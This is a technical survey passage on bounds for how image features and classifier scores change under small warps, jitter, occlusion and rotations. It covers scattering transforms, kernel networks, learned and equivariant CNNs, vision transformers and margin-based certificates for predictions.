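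The counterexample does not contradict Mallat's theorem, since neither the gradient of τ_n nor K(τ_n) shrinks. It shows that the gradient term cannot be replaced by a weaker measure of the field. The counterexample also relies on ever finer detail in the signal. For any fixed signal with a square-integrable slope, the features of the warped signal converge to those of the original as the displacement tends to zero. On a pixel grid, the ripple's period cannot be shorter than 2 pixels. Squeezing the ripple with a height of 1 pixel and a period of 28 pixels to that limit reduces its height to 1/14 pixel but leaves its gradient at 0.22.

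Between the two results lie the Lipschitz fields, whose gradient stays bounded but may jump. Software produces such fields when it stores displacements at the corners of a triangular mesh and interpolates linearly inside each triangle. From the way the quantities scale, Nicola and Trapasso expect the bound

C (2^(−J) ‖τ‖∞ + ‖∇τ‖∞) ‖f‖,

but in 2022 they considered a proof out of reach. The summary of their thresholds in *The Stability Landscape in Wave-Packet Scattering* likewise covers only exponents above and below 1.

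Nicola and Trapasso prove a slightly weaker bound for images without frequencies above a limit R. The displacement term is multiplied by a power of log(e + 2^J R), and the gradient term by (1 + 2^J R)^ε, where ε can be any positive number. With an 8-pixel window, ε = 0.1 and R = π radians per pixel, the highest frequency along a row of pixels, the gradient factor is 1.4. But the value of C is unknown and depends on ε. The proof also assumes that the sum of the layer norms grows no faster than a power of log R. They can justify this assumption in one dimension and expect it to hold for images.

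### Jitter, tears and occlusion

These theorems are poorly suited to pixel jitter, in which every pixel moves independently of its neighbours, because even small displacements can produce a large gradient. If each pixel moves up to 0.1 pixel left or right, the displacements of two neighbours can differ by 0.2 pixel, and a field that passes through both has a gradient of at least 0.2. The 28-pixel ripple has a similar gradient but moves pixels ten times as far. With jitter of 0.3 pixel, the gradient can reach 0.6, which is above the limit of 1/2.

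The displacement jumps at a tear, such as when a screen shows the top of one video frame above the bottom of the next and the two parts of a moving object no longer line up. The displacement's gradient is infinite at the tear, however small the offset. The same kind of jump occurs along the outline of an object that moves in front of a fixed background.

A displacement field cannot represent occlusion. If someone puts a white sticker on a dark road sign, the original sign has no white points that the field could move into place. The only available bound is then the pixel distance. If the sticker covers 100 pixels with contrast 1, a nonexpansive representation changes by at most √100 = 10, which can be a large part of the norm of a small image.

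### Filters with thin frequency bands

Curvelets and shearlets, which represent edges with few coefficients, have thinner frequency bands than wavelets and distinguish directions more finely. *The Stability Landscape in Wave-Packet Scattering* describes such filters with an exponent β between 0 and 1. A band around frequency 2^j is about 2^(βj) wide perpendicular to the frequency vector. In the paper's arrangement, neighbouring directions are 36° × 2^(−(1−β)j) apart.

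| Filters | β | Angle between neighbouring bands at 16 cycles per picture width | The same at 64 cycles | Image regularity needed for a linear bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wavelets | 1 | 36° | 36° | finite norm, at finite depth |
| Curvelets, wave atoms | 1/2 | 9° | 4.5° | H^(1/2) |
| Gabor filters | 0 | 2.25° | 0.56° | H^1 |

Rotating a patch of stripes with frequency about 2^j by a small angle θ, in radians, moves its frequency vector sideways by about θ·2^j. Moving the vector out of a band of width 2^(βj) therefore takes an angle of order 2^(−(1−β)j). When β is below 1, this angle tends to zero as the stripes become finer, so a tiny rotation can move the energy of very fine stripes from one band to another.

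The proof uses this to bound the change in the features from below. It starts from a patch of stripes whose frequencies all lie in a small ball inside a single band. The filter for that band responds with an envelope of fixed shape, which local averaging turns into a feature of fixed size. The warp, a rotation combined with a very slight change of scale, moves the ball out of every band it previously touched. The original filter's output is then exactly zero, and so is its feature. The features therefore change by a fixed fraction of the patch's norm, although the gradient of the warp is only of order 2^(−(1−β)j).

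A rotation of the whole plane moves points arbitrarily far, so the proof smoothly reduces the displacement field to zero beyond a fixed distance, where the patch has little energy left. The field and its derivatives of every order then shrink at the same rate, 2^(−(1−β)j), so requiring a smoother warp would not prevent the failure. In Nicola and Trapasso's counterexample, by contrast, the gradient stays large. The failure already occurs in the linear filtering step, before any absolute value is taken. Deeper layers cannot remove it, because the features they add never reduce the distance between two feature vectors.

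The theorem assumes that each filter vanishes outside its band and is neither too weak nor too irregular in the middle of the band. The paper constructs a smooth family of filters that meets these conditions for every β, but does not claim that all filters called curvelets or shearlets meet them.

Stability returns if the image has little energy at high frequencies. The Sobolev norm of order s expresses this by giving high frequencies more weight:

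‖f‖²_(H^s) = ∫ (1 + |ω|²)^s |f̂(ω)|² dω.

For s = 0, the H^s norm is the ordinary norm, up to a constant factor, and for s = 1 it also includes the norm of the slope. The patch of stripes at frequency 2^j has an H^s norm of order 2^(sj), so a bound proportional to the warp's size times this norm would be of order 2^((s−(1−β))j). If s is below 1 − β, no such bound can hold, because it would tend to zero as j grows while the features still move by a fixed amount.

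At s = 1 − β the paper proves a matching upper bound. For every Lipschitz field whose gradient stays below a fixed limit smaller than 1,

‖S L_τ f − S f‖ ≤ C (‖τ‖∞ + ‖∇τ‖∞) ‖f‖_(H^(1−β)),

where S is the scattering transform with these filters and all its layers. In two respects this is better than the wavelet theorem, since it needs no continuity of the gradient and no separate assumption about the sum of the layer norms. Each absolute value removes the rapid oscillation of a filter response and so lowers its Sobolev norm, and the norms of successive layers fall at least geometrically. The argument excludes β = 1, and the paper does not claim that C stays bounded as β approaches 1. It gives no numerical value for C.

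Pictures with sharp edges lie close to the threshold for curvelets. A uniform disc on a uniform background belongs to H^s for every s below 1/2 but not for s = 1/2. The linear bound therefore covers the disc for β > 1/2 but not for β = 1/2, the case of curvelets, which were designed to represent edges. This gap matters little at finite resolution, because the disc's H^(1/2) norm grows only like the square root of the logarithm of the resolution. The angle between bands matters more in practice. A 5-degree rotation moves stripes at 64 cycles per picture width (a period of 3.5 pixels in a 224-pixel photograph) by more than one curvelet band, but by only a seventh of the angle between wavelet bands.

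### A one-dimensional transform with explicit constants

None of the scattering theorems so far gives a numerical constant for general warps. *Random Dyadic Shift Scattering* (Chung, 2026) gives one for a related transform, but only for one-dimensional signals. The transform divides the line into intervals of length 1, then divides each interval into halves, and so on for J + 1 scales. On each interval it measures how much the left half of the signal differs from the right half, using a Haar function, which is a step up followed by a step down. It multiplies this number by a fixed pattern made of two smaller Haar functions of opposite sign, one on each half. It then adds the patterns from all scales, takes the absolute value and averages the result over all offsets of the grid of intervals.

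Write Ψ for the transform up to this point, before the final local averaging. If ‖τ′‖∞ ≤ 1/2, then

‖Ψ L_τ f − L_τ Ψ f‖ ≤ (√2 + 2√(J+1) + √48 (J+1)) ‖τ′‖∞ ‖f‖,

and the factor in brackets is at most 10.4(J+1). The displacement ‖τ‖∞ does not appear. Because the average includes every offset of the grid, shifting the signal simply shifts Ψf. The value of L_τ Ψf at x is therefore exactly what Ψ would give at x if the whole signal moved by τ(x), and only differences between τ(x) and the displacements nearby cause an error. The final local averaging brings the displacement back, as in Mallat's theorem, through a term proportional to 2^(−J)‖τ‖∞.

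Averaging over offsets also improves how the error depends on the gradient. A Haar function jumps at the ends and the middle of its interval, and a warp can carry part of the signal across a jump. With a fixed grid, a signal may have all its energy close to the jumps, and the error is then of order √‖τ′‖∞. A random offset places a given point that close to a jump only with probability proportional to ‖τ′‖∞, which reduces the typical error to order ‖τ′‖∞.

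For four scales the factor in brackets is about 33. The two terms on the left differ by at most about 2‖f‖, so the bound is informative only for gradients below about 0.06. Keeping a separate feature for each scale lowers the factor to 19, and a second layer doubles it. The true error may be much smaller. For one smooth test warp, Chung computed a worst-case error, before taking absolute values, of about 2.0 to 2.2 times ‖τ′‖∞, which did not visibly grow with the number of scales. The proved factor at eight scales is 62. The computation applies only to that warp and does not replace the proof.

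Chung also proves a bound that does not grow with J, but its constant is not explicit, because part of the proof relies on a general theorem about singular integrals that gives no usable value. This bound requires a smooth wavelet instead of the Haar function, and a twice differentiable warp. For Haar functions and general warps, a bound independent of J is still a conjecture.

For smooth wavelets on a single fixed grid, Chung proves that the error under a uniform stretch grows at least like σ√(J+1) if a certain number σ is positive. Numerically, σ is positive for both wavelets Chung tested, but only about 0.0065 at a gradient of 0.1. Ignoring an unspecified constant, σ√(J+1) would reach 0.1 only after more than 200 scales. The growth rules out a bound that is uniform in J for a single grid, but it would hardly affect a transform of realistic size.

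### Bounds from the smoothness of the image

Another kind of bound compares the warped image with the original before any filter acts. Moving gradually from x to x − τ(x) and adding up the changes in brightness gives

f(x − τ(x)) − f(x) = −∫₀¹ τ(x) · ∇f(x − tτ(x)) dt.

The integrand is at most ‖τ‖∞ times the slope of the image at a displaced point. Displacing the points can increase the norm of the slope by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ‖∇τ‖∞), because the warp may enlarge steep areas. If ‖∇τ‖∞ ≤ 1/2, it follows that

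‖L_τ f − f‖ ≤ 2 ‖τ‖∞ ‖∇f‖.

For any nonexpansive Φ, the distance between Φ(L_τ f) and Φ(f) obeys the same bound.

This argument assumes only that Φ is nonexpansive, so it applies equally to a scattering transform, a trained network with Lipschitz constant at most 1, and the identity map. It therefore cannot explain why one architecture is more stable than another. By contrast, the theorems of Mallat, of Nicola and Trapasso for C^(1+α) fields, and of *The Stability Landscape in Wave-Packet Scattering* depend on how the filters divide up the frequencies. The right-hand side of the smoothness bound can be calculated entirely from the image and the warp, which makes the bound a candidate for certificates.

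Wiatowski and Bölcskei (2015), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Based on Semi-Discrete Frames*, used this approach for images with no frequencies above R. Each layer can use a different set of filters, including Gabor filters, curvelets and shearlets, provided that no layer increases the norm. For an image, if no entry of ∇τ exceeds 1/4, the features change by at most C R ‖τ‖∞ ‖f‖, where C does not depend on the filters. The theorem also covers a gradual change of phase, which adds a second term to the bound.

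For a band-limited image, the frequency limit R can replace the slope in the bound, because ‖∇f‖ ≤ 2πR‖f‖ when R is in cycles per pixel. If the finest detail has a period of 20 pixels, a one-pixel shift changes the image by at most 31% of its norm. At the pixel grid's limit of half a cycle per pixel, the bound is 314%. No shift can change an image by more than twice its norm, so at that limit the bound is useless for shifts above 0.64 pixel. Every digital image is band-limited in this sense, but R is often too high for the bound to help.

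For images between these extremes, *The Stability Landscape in Wave-Packet Scattering* gives a bound proportional to ‖τ‖∞^s ‖f‖_(H^s), for s between 0 and 1. The exponent s is the best possible for the distance between the original and warped images, even if the warp is a shift. Using the structure of the filters can give a larger exponent. For an image in H^(1/2) and filters with β = 1/2, making the warp 100 times smaller makes the smoothness bound 10 times smaller and the filter-based bound 100 times smaller. With Gabor filters, both approaches need an image in H^1 and give a linear bound, so using the filter structure brings no gain.

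### A disc with a sharp edge

The bound with ‖∇f‖ does not apply to images with sharp edges, because the slope at a sharp edge is infinite. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks on Cartoon Functions* (Grohs et al.) gives a bound for such images that grows with the square root of the displacement.

A white disc with a radius of 8 pixels and a contrast of 1 on a black background has a norm equal to the square root of its area, √(64π) ≈ 14.2. Shifting the disc by a small distance t uncovers a crescent on one side and covers another on the other, each with an area of about 16t, so the pixel distance is about √(32t). A shift of 1 pixel changes the image by 40% of its norm, and a shift of 0.1 pixel changes it by 13%.

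Blurring the edge restores linear growth for small shifts. Suppose the brightness falls from 1 to 0 over a width of 1 pixel. The slope is then 1 in a ring with an area of about 16π and zero elsewhere, so ‖∇f‖ ≈ 7.1. For a shift, the gradient of the field is zero, so the factor 2 in the smoothness bound becomes 1 and the image changes by at most 7.1t. A sharper edge gives a larger bound, since ‖∇f‖ grows like one over the square root of the edge's width.

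Scattering features change at most linearly with the size of a shift, even if the edge is perfectly sharp. Convolutions and absolute values commute with shifts, so we only need to bound the effect of a shift on the final averaging. For a Gaussian window with a standard deviation of 8 pixels, a shift of t pixels changes an averaged map by at most √(π/2)·t/8 times the norm of the map before averaging. With paths of length 0, 1 and 2, the squared norms of the maps add up to at most 3‖f‖², so the features move by at most √3 · √(π/2) · t/8 · ‖f‖ ≈ 0.27t‖f‖.

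| Shift in pixels | Pixel distance, sharp disc | Smoothness bound, edge 1 pixel wide | Bound on scattering features, sharp disc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 50% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 13% | 5% | 2.7% |
| 0.01 | 4% | 0.5% | 0.27% |

All percentages are relative to the norm of the sharp disc. Any convolutional filters that preserve the norm, not just wavelets, would give the same figures in the last column. Wavelets are necessary when the warp stretches or rotates the disc, and the constant for that part of the bound is unknown.

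### Fields with no smoothness at all

If the image has limited resolution, a bound is possible even for jitter and tears. Nicola and Trapasso (2021), in *On the Stability of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, require only that the displacements are bounded. They consider images that are sums of copies of a fixed bump, placed on a grid with spacing s. Such an image cannot change much over distances far below s, so it hardly matters whether neighbouring points move together. For two-dimensional images and any Φ with Lipschitz constant L, the features move by at most

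C L (‖τ‖∞ / s) ‖f‖.

The constant C depends on the shape of the bump and has no stated value. If s is 1 pixel, jitter of 0.1 pixel gives a bound of 0.1·C·L·‖f‖, the same as for a smooth shift of 0.1 pixel.

A version of the bound for random displacement fields uses an average displacement instead of the largest one. The displacement's length must have the same distribution at every point, but it may be unbounded, as with Gaussian jitter. For images, the expected squared change in the features is at most a constant times the mean squared displacement. The constant includes a smoothness norm of the image that is finite only for continuous images, so this version does not cover the sharp disc.

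Because the bound depends on ‖τ‖∞/s, finer images get a weaker guarantee. Mallat's theorem instead divides the displacement by the width of the averaging window, which the designer of the transform can choose. Nicola and Trapasso show that no such improvement is possible for irregular fields, even with wavelet scattering. One example is an image of stripes of width s with brightness alternating between 1 and −1. A field that leaves the bright stripes in place and moves every point of the dark ones by s copies a bright stripe over each dark one, making the image uniformly bright. This moves the energy from the wavelet bands of the stripes to the lowest frequencies, so the features before and after have almost nothing in common, and widening the averaging window does not bring them closer together.

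## Deformation bounds for kernel and learned convolutional representations

Mallat's theorem applies to fixed wavelet filters. A convolutional neural network also filters the image, applies a pointwise nonlinearity and averages locally, but it learns its filters from labelled examples, and they need not be wavelets. Alberto Bietti and Julien Mairal extend the theory to such networks in *Group Invariance, Stability to Deformations, and Complexity of Deep Convolutional Representations*. They first prove a deformation bound for features that come from a kernel and need no training. They then show that many trained networks are linear functions of these features, so the bound depends on training only through a single number.

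### Convolutional kernel networks

A kernel is a function K(z, z′) that measures the similarity of two inputs as the inner product of their feature vectors, φ(z) and φ(z′). The vectors may have infinitely many entries, because a program can compute K without writing them out. A convolutional kernel network applies kernels to small patches of an image, layer by layer.

Each layer begins with patch extraction, which collects the values of the current feature map in a small neighbourhood of every point. With 3 × 3 patches on the handwritten 7, each pixel receives a list of nine grey values. The network then replaces every patch z by φ(z), using a kernel of the form

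K(z, z′) = ‖z‖ ‖z′‖ g(cos θ),

where θ is the angle between the two patches. The function g is a power series with no negative coefficients, and both g(1) and its slope g′(1) equal 1. One example is g(u) = e^(u−1), for which φ(z) contains weighted products of any number of patch entries. The condition g(1) = 1 gives φ(z) the same norm as z. The condition on the slope implies g(u) ≥ u, so

‖φ(z) − φ(z′)‖² = ‖z‖² + ‖z′‖² − 2‖z‖ ‖z′‖ g(cos θ) ≤ ‖z − z′‖²,

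and the kernel map is nonexpansive. For two patches of norm 1 with cos θ = 0.9, the distance falls slightly, from 0.447 to 0.436.

Layer k ends with pooling, a Gaussian blur whose width σ_k usually grows geometrically with depth. The next layer extracts patches from the blurred map. In practice, the network projects each φ(z) onto the span of the features of a limited number of anchor patches. Projections never increase distances, so the stability theorem also covers this version, although the projection loses some information.

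### The stability theorem

Let Φ_n(f) be the feature map after n layers, including an initial blur of width σ₀ that represents the camera sensor. Suppose that the patches in layer k have a radius of at most κσ_(k−1), for a fixed number κ. If ‖∇τ‖∞ ≤ 1/2, then for every image f of finite norm

‖Φ_n(L_τ f) − Φ_n(f)‖ ≤ (C₁ (1 + n) ‖∇τ‖∞ + C₂ ‖τ‖∞ / σ_n) ‖f‖.

The warp acts on f before the sensor blur, so the theorem describes a scene that moves in front of a camera. If software rotates a stored picture instead, interpolation adds an error that the theorem does not cover.

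As in Mallat's proof, the argument moves the warp through the layers one at a time and adds up the errors. The kernel map causes no error because it acts on each point separately, but patch extraction does. The patch entry at offset c from x holds the image value at x + c − τ(x + c) if the warp comes first, and at x + c − τ(x) if it comes afterwards. These two points are at most |c| ‖∇τ‖∞ apart, but a sharp image can change completely over that distance. The blur from the previous layer prevents this, which is why the theorem limits the patch radius to a multiple of the blur width.

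Both constants can be computed. For a Gaussian blur in the plane, C₂ is about 5. The proof contains a formula for C₁, which gives roughly 9,000 for κ = 1. This value is so large mainly because the proof replaces the Gaussian with a function that decays much more slowly.

Keeping the Gaussian gives a far smaller constant. With lengths in units of the blur width, the warp changes the weight h(v) at offset v to h(v + δ), where |δ| ≤ ‖∇τ‖∞ (|v| + κ). To first order, the weights change by at most |∇h(v)| |δ|, which integrates to at most (2 + 1.25κ) ‖∇τ‖∞. The warp also changes areas, which adds about 2‖∇τ‖∞, so C₁ is close to 4 + 1.25κ for small gradients. With higher-order terms included, C₁ stays below 10 for κ ≤ 2 and ‖∇τ‖∞ ≤ 0.1.

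A 1-degree rotation of a 28-pixel digit has a gradient of 0.017 and moves the corners by 0.35 pixels. With two layers, κ = 2, a final blur of 8 pixels and C₁ = 10, the features move by at most 0.52 + 0.22 = 0.74 times the norm of the image. For a 5-degree rotation, the gradient term alone is 2.6, and the bound is useless because no two feature maps of this kind can be that far apart. Even 0.74 may be too large to help, since pooling can shrink the norm of the features well below that of the image. Bietti and Mairal guarantee only that the norm of the features is at least that of the image after all the blurs.

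### Comparison with the scattering bound

| | Scattering transform | Convolutional kernel network |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the gradient | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Displacement term | ‖τ‖∞ / 2^J | ‖τ‖∞ / σ_n |
| Gradient term | ‖∇τ‖∞ times a logarithm | ‖∇τ‖∞ |
| Second-derivative term | ‖Hτ‖∞ | none |
| Factor for depth | m, on all three terms | 1 + n, on the gradient term only |
| Finest detail in the image | no limit | set by the first blur, σ₀ |
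| Filters | fixed wavelets | any filter on patches of limited radius |

The displacement terms in the two bounds match because 2^J and σ_n are both the width of the last averaging window. The kernel network's bound has no second-derivative term because the network has a finest scale. Mallat needed that term to control the infinitely many scales below any given pixel size.

The limit on detail makes the kernel bound grow with the logarithm of the resolution, whereas Mallat's bound does not depend on resolution. If each layer doubles the blur width, going from 1 pixel to 32 takes five layers, and every halving of σ₀ adds another layer.

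A uniform bound for images of unlimited detail would be hard to obtain, because the same kernel features must work for every filter. Bietti and Mairal give the example of a network whose first layer contains a high-frequency cosine filter on a large patch. A small warp can change the network's output greatly. Since the network is a linear function of the kernel features, the features must change by at least the change in output divided by the network's norm.

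Bietti and Mairal's C₁ grows like κ³ for images, so they conclude that many layers with small patches are more stable than a few layers with large ones. However, this compares upper bounds, and the direct estimate of C₁ grows only linearly in κ for small gradients, so the case for small patches is much weaker.

Their experiment offers some independent support. They computed two-layer kernel features for MNIST digits and measured how far the features moved under random smooth warps. The distance grew almost linearly with the size of the warp, and larger patches sometimes increased it. On average, small warps moved the features less than replacing the digit with another of the same class, and replacing it with a digit of a different class moved them the most. The kernel had g′(1) ≈ 2.4, so it was not nonexpansive, and the theorem applies to it only with an extra factor of about 2.4 for the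 two layers.

### The norm of a trained predictor

A classifier's score for one class is a function s of the image. If it has the form s(f) = ⟨w, Φ_n(f)⟩ for some weight vector w, it belongs to the kernel's function space, known as a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. Its norm ‖s‖ is the length of the shortest w that produces it. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

|s(L_τ f) − s(f)| ≤ ‖s‖ ‖Φ_n(L_τ f) − Φ_n(f)‖.

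If the norm is 3 and a warp moves the features by at most 0.2, the score changes by at most 0.6. Whether that can change the label depends on the margin.

For a linear classifier on scattering features, the same inequality holds with the classifier's weights. The kernel version is more general because s can be a whole convolutional network with learned filters in every layer. The features Φ_n are the same for all networks of a given architecture, and the learned weights affect only ‖s‖.

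Bietti and Mairal prove that a network lies in this space if it pools linearly, ends in a linear layer and has a suitably smooth activation function σ, the nonlinear function applied after each filter. For a filter w and a patch z, the first layer computes

‖z‖ σ(⟨w, z⟩ / ‖z‖).

Deeper layers have the same form, except that they divide by the norm of the corresponding patch in the kernel representation, not the network's own. Write σ(u) as a power series with coefficients a_j, and let b_j be the coefficients of g. The construction works if

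C_σ²(λ²) = Σ_j (a_j² / b_j) λ^(2j)

is finite for every λ. A power of u that has little weight in the kernel is thus expensive to use in the network.

Applying C_σ² once per layer gives a bound on the norm. For two layers with weights W₁ and W₂ and a final linear layer w₃,

‖s‖² ≤ ‖w₃‖² C_σ²(‖W₂‖² C_σ²(‖W₁‖²)),

where ‖W₁‖ combines all the entries of the first-layer filters and ‖W₂‖ averages, over the patch, the squares of the largest factors by which the weight matrices stretch a vector. If g(u) = e^(u−1) and the activation is the same function, then C_σ²(λ²) = e^(λ²−1). As long as ‖W₁‖ and ‖W₂‖ are at most 1, the norm of s is at most ‖w₃‖. If both are 2, the first layer gives e³ ≈ 20 and the second gives e^(4·20−1) = e⁷⁹, so the bound on ‖s‖ is about 10¹⁷ ‖w₃‖. The true norm may be far smaller, but nobody can read it off the weights.

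Some tasks require a predictor with a large norm. For example, if a "1" and a "7" differ by a slight warp and their features are 0.1 apart, a predictor needs a norm of at least 20 to give them scores that differ by 2.

### ReLU networks and growth with depth

Most convolutional networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. Its kink at zero rules out a power series, so ReLU networks fall outside the function space. A smoothed ReLU qualifies for some kernels. For ordinary ReLU networks with Gaussian pooling, Bietti and Mairal prove a separate bound:

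|s(L_τ f) − s(f)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖W₁‖₂ ⋯ ‖W_n‖₂ (C₁ (1 + n) ‖∇τ‖∞ + C₂ ‖τ‖∞ / σ_n) ‖f‖.

Here w is the final linear layer, and the spectral norm ‖W_k‖₂ is the largest factor by which layer k can stretch a patch. The proof is the same as before, except that each layer can multiply the accumulated error by up to its spectral norm, so the product of these norms replaces ‖s‖.

Standard training does not keep learned layers nonexpansive. Ten layers with a spectral norm of 1.5 multiply the bound by about 58, and ten with a norm of 2 multiply it by 1,024. Shrinking the weights after training doesn't help. In a ReLU network without bias terms, dividing one layer's weights by 10 divides the bound by 10, along with every score and margin.

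*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a 2026 review, gives the same product as an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of a network with fully connected or convolutional layers and nonexpansive activations. This bound can be much too large. If one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, each has a spectral norm of 2 and the product is 4, even though the two layers together leave positive inputs unchanged.

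A large product of spectral norms therefore does not prove that a network is unstable. Bietti and Mairal nevertheless suspect that trained networks have large norms, because tiny amounts of pixel noise can change their predictions. They note that ordinary training controls neither the function-space norm nor the product. In a convolutional kernel network, the norm of the last layer's weights bounds ‖s‖, and a standard penalty on those weights during training keeps that bound small.

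Training the early layers can even remove the Lipschitz property. Bietti and Mairal (2019), in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, study very wide networks whose weights barely move during training. Such a network behaves like a linear model on fixed features, and the corresponding kernel is called the neural tangent kernel. If training adjusts only the last layer of a two-layer ReLU network, the features are nonexpansive. If it adjusts both layers, they have no finite Lipschitz constant, and the best bound in the paper is

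‖Φ(x) − Φ(y)‖ ≤ √(min(‖x‖, ‖y‖) ‖x − y‖) + 2‖x − y‖.

For two inputs of norm 1 at a distance of 0.0001, the square-root bound allows the features to move by about 0.01, a hundred times as far. The square root comes from the first-layer weights, whose influence on the output switches on or off abruptly when a ReLU's input crosses zero. The convolutional version still has a deformation guarantee, but a weaker one. Networks of finite width lie outside this function space, so the guarantee may not apply to them.

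### Restricting learned filters to low frequencies

A different approach limits the filters themselves. Qiu, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *DCFNet*, prove a bound for ordinary convolutional networks in terms of two numbers per layer. B adds up the absolute values of the filters, and C adds up their slopes, weighted by the distance from the filter's centre. Filters that oscillate quickly have steep slopes and a large C. If B and C are below 1 in all L layers, the activation is nonexpansive and ‖∇τ‖∞ < 1/5, then

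‖L_τ Φ(f) − Φ(L_τ f)‖ ≤ 8L ‖∇τ‖∞ ‖f‖.

This bound has an explicit constant and covers learned filters directly. For three layers and the gradient of a 1-degree rotation, it is 42% of the norm of the image. It compares the features of the warped image with the warped features of the original, so certifying a classifier also requires a bound on the difference between the original's feature maps before and after warping. The paper proves such a bound, which is proportional to ‖τ‖∞ and decreases as the filters of the last layer widen.

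To keep B and C small, Qiu and colleagues build each filter from a few low-frequency Fourier–Bessel functions, which are fixed patterns on a disc. Training adjusts only their coefficients. A weighted sum of these coefficients, with larger weights for higher frequencies, then bounds both B and C. In their experiments, networks with such filters classified images about as accurately as ordinary networks.

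Even with high frequencies left out, training can still produce large coefficients, so B and C are not guaranteed to be smaller than 1. Qiu and colleagues argue that standard normalisation layers maintain the condition "qualitatively", but a proof about a particular network would require computing B and C from its trained weights.

### Networks that treat rotations exactly

In all the bounds so far, a rotation counts as a warp with a nonzero gradient, which makes the bound larger. An equivariant network avoids this increase by design. When the image rotates, the network's feature maps rotate and exchange their orientation channels in a known way, so averaging over positions and orientations at the end gives features that do not change.

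Cheng, Qiu and colleagues (2018), in *RotDCF*, combined this design with low-frequency filters for rotations, and *Scaling-Translation-Equivariant Networks with Decomposed Convolutional Filters* (2019) did so for changes of scale. Gao, Lin and Zhu (2022), in *Deformation Robust Roto-Scale-Translation Equivariant CNNs*, treat both together. They model a real transformation as a small warp τ followed by an exact rotation, a scaling by 2^β and a shift. If the filter coefficients satisfy a bound similar to Qiu and colleagues' and ‖∇τ‖∞ < 1/5, the features differ from the exactly transformed features of the original by at most

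2^(β+1) (4L ‖∇τ‖∞ + 2^(−j_L) ‖τ‖∞) ‖f‖,

where 2^(j_L) is the filter radius in the last layer. Without scaling, the gradient term is 8L ‖∇τ‖∞, as in *DCFNet*. But τ now contains only what is left of the transformation after removing the exact part. For a pure 5-degree rotation, τ is zero and so is the bound.

That result holds for a continuous plane and a continuous range of angles, so it does not cover the pixel grid or the finite set of orientations and scales that a program stores. With eight orientations, for example, neighbouring channels are 45 degrees apart, and the theorem does not bound the error for a rotation by 5 degrees.

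Bietti and Mairal also gave a general construction for kernel networks that are equivariant to groups of transformations, and worked it out for rotations combined with shifts. *Stability Analysis of Equivariant Convolutional Representations* (Roy Chowdhury, 2024) analyses the construction in more detail, adds examples such as rotations in three dimensions, and states a stability bound for groups that combine shifts with other transformations. The bound has the same form as the original, with the factor 1 + n on the gradient and 1/σ_n on the displacement. In a test with two-layer networks on rotated MNIST digits, the equivariant features moved less under random warps than those of an ordinary kernel network. The paper only outlines how trained equivariant networks would fit into the kernel's function space and gives no bound on their norms.

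### Recent work and vision transformers

No comparable bound for a complete trained convolutional network or vision transformer seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. King, Mixon and colleagues (2026), in *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks*, come close with explicit bounds for affine changes of the image, such as rotation, scaling and shear. Each bound covers a single pooled wavelet coefficient, not a classifier's score.

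A vision transformer cuts the image into non-overlapping patches, turns each patch into a vector called a token, and lets the tokens exchange information through a step called attention. Several parts of Bietti and Mairal's proof have no counterpart in this design. A one-pixel shift moves content across patch borders without any blur to soften the effect, so even shifts introduce an error that a proof would have to bound. Each patch also receives a code for its position, which does not move with the picture.

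Attention is also difficult to bound because it multiplies tokens by one another. *Vision Transformer Finetuning Benefits from Non-Smooth Components* (2026) bounds how quickly the attention weights change, but the bound grows with the tokens' norm and requires a limit on that norm. A ReLU layer needs no such limit because it has one Lipschitz constant for all inputs.

Other recent papers address parts of the problem. *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations* (2026) examines whether small rotations change the positional encoding only slightly. *Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer* (2026) proves exact equivariance to a set of rotations and reflections, but this does not bound the effect of a general smooth warp.

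The previous section's bounds from image smoothness apply to transformers if the trained network is nonexpansive. *The Stability Landscape in Wave-Packet Scattering* shows that such a bound requires little smoothness. Even with a norm that weights high frequencies only logarithmically, one bound holds for all nonexpansive networks, although the features may then change much more than in proportion to the size of the warp.

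## From a stability bound to a certificate for a trained classifier

Turning a deformation-stability bound into a certificate requires knowing how far the features can move before the predicted class changes. For a linear classifier, a short calculation gives this distance exactly.

### The margin condition

Suppose that training has produced a weight vector w_j and an offset b_j for each class j, so that the score of class j is

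s_j = ⟨w_j, Φ(f)⟩ + b_j.

Let c be the predicted class, and let δ = Φ(L_τ f) − Φ(f) be the change that a warp causes in the features. The lead of c over another class j changes by ⟨w_c − w_j, δ⟩, because the offsets cancel. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the lead shrinks by at most ‖w_c − w_j‖ ‖δ‖. It therefore stays positive as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than (s_c − s_j)/‖w_c − w_j‖. The label cannot change if this holds for every rival class:

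‖Φ(L_τ f) − Φ(f)‖ < ρ(f), with ρ(f) = min over j ≠ c of (s_c − s_j) / ‖w_c − w_j‖.

Geometrically, ρ(f) is the distance from the features to the nearest decision boundary. Any larger bound on the size of δ would allow some perturbations to move the features across this boundary, although warps may never produce those perturbations.

The nearest boundary may be with a class other than the one with the second-highest score. The handwritten 7 has scores of 4.1 for "7", 2.6 for "1" and 2.1 for "9". If ‖w₇ − w₁‖ = 3 and ‖w₇ − w₉‖ = 5, the boundary with "1" is 1.5/3 = 0.5 away and the boundary with "9" is 2.0/5 = 0.4 away. If all other boundaries are farther away, ρ is 0.4.

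With Mallat's bound for paths shorter than m, the condition becomes

C m ‖f‖ K(τ) < ρ(f).

This would certify the image against every field with ‖∇τ‖∞ ≤ 1/2 and K(τ) < ρ(f)/(C m ‖f‖). The trained weights and the image determine every term in this upper limit on K(τ) except C.

If a neural network replaces the linear head, its Lipschitz constant takes the place of the weights. Let L be the largest factor by which the network can stretch distances between feature vectors and score vectors. The lead of c over j is the inner product of the score vector with a vector that has 1 at position c, −1 at position j and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2, so the lead changes by at most √2 L ‖δ‖. With M for the margin, the label is safe if

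√2 L C m ‖f‖ K(τ) < M.

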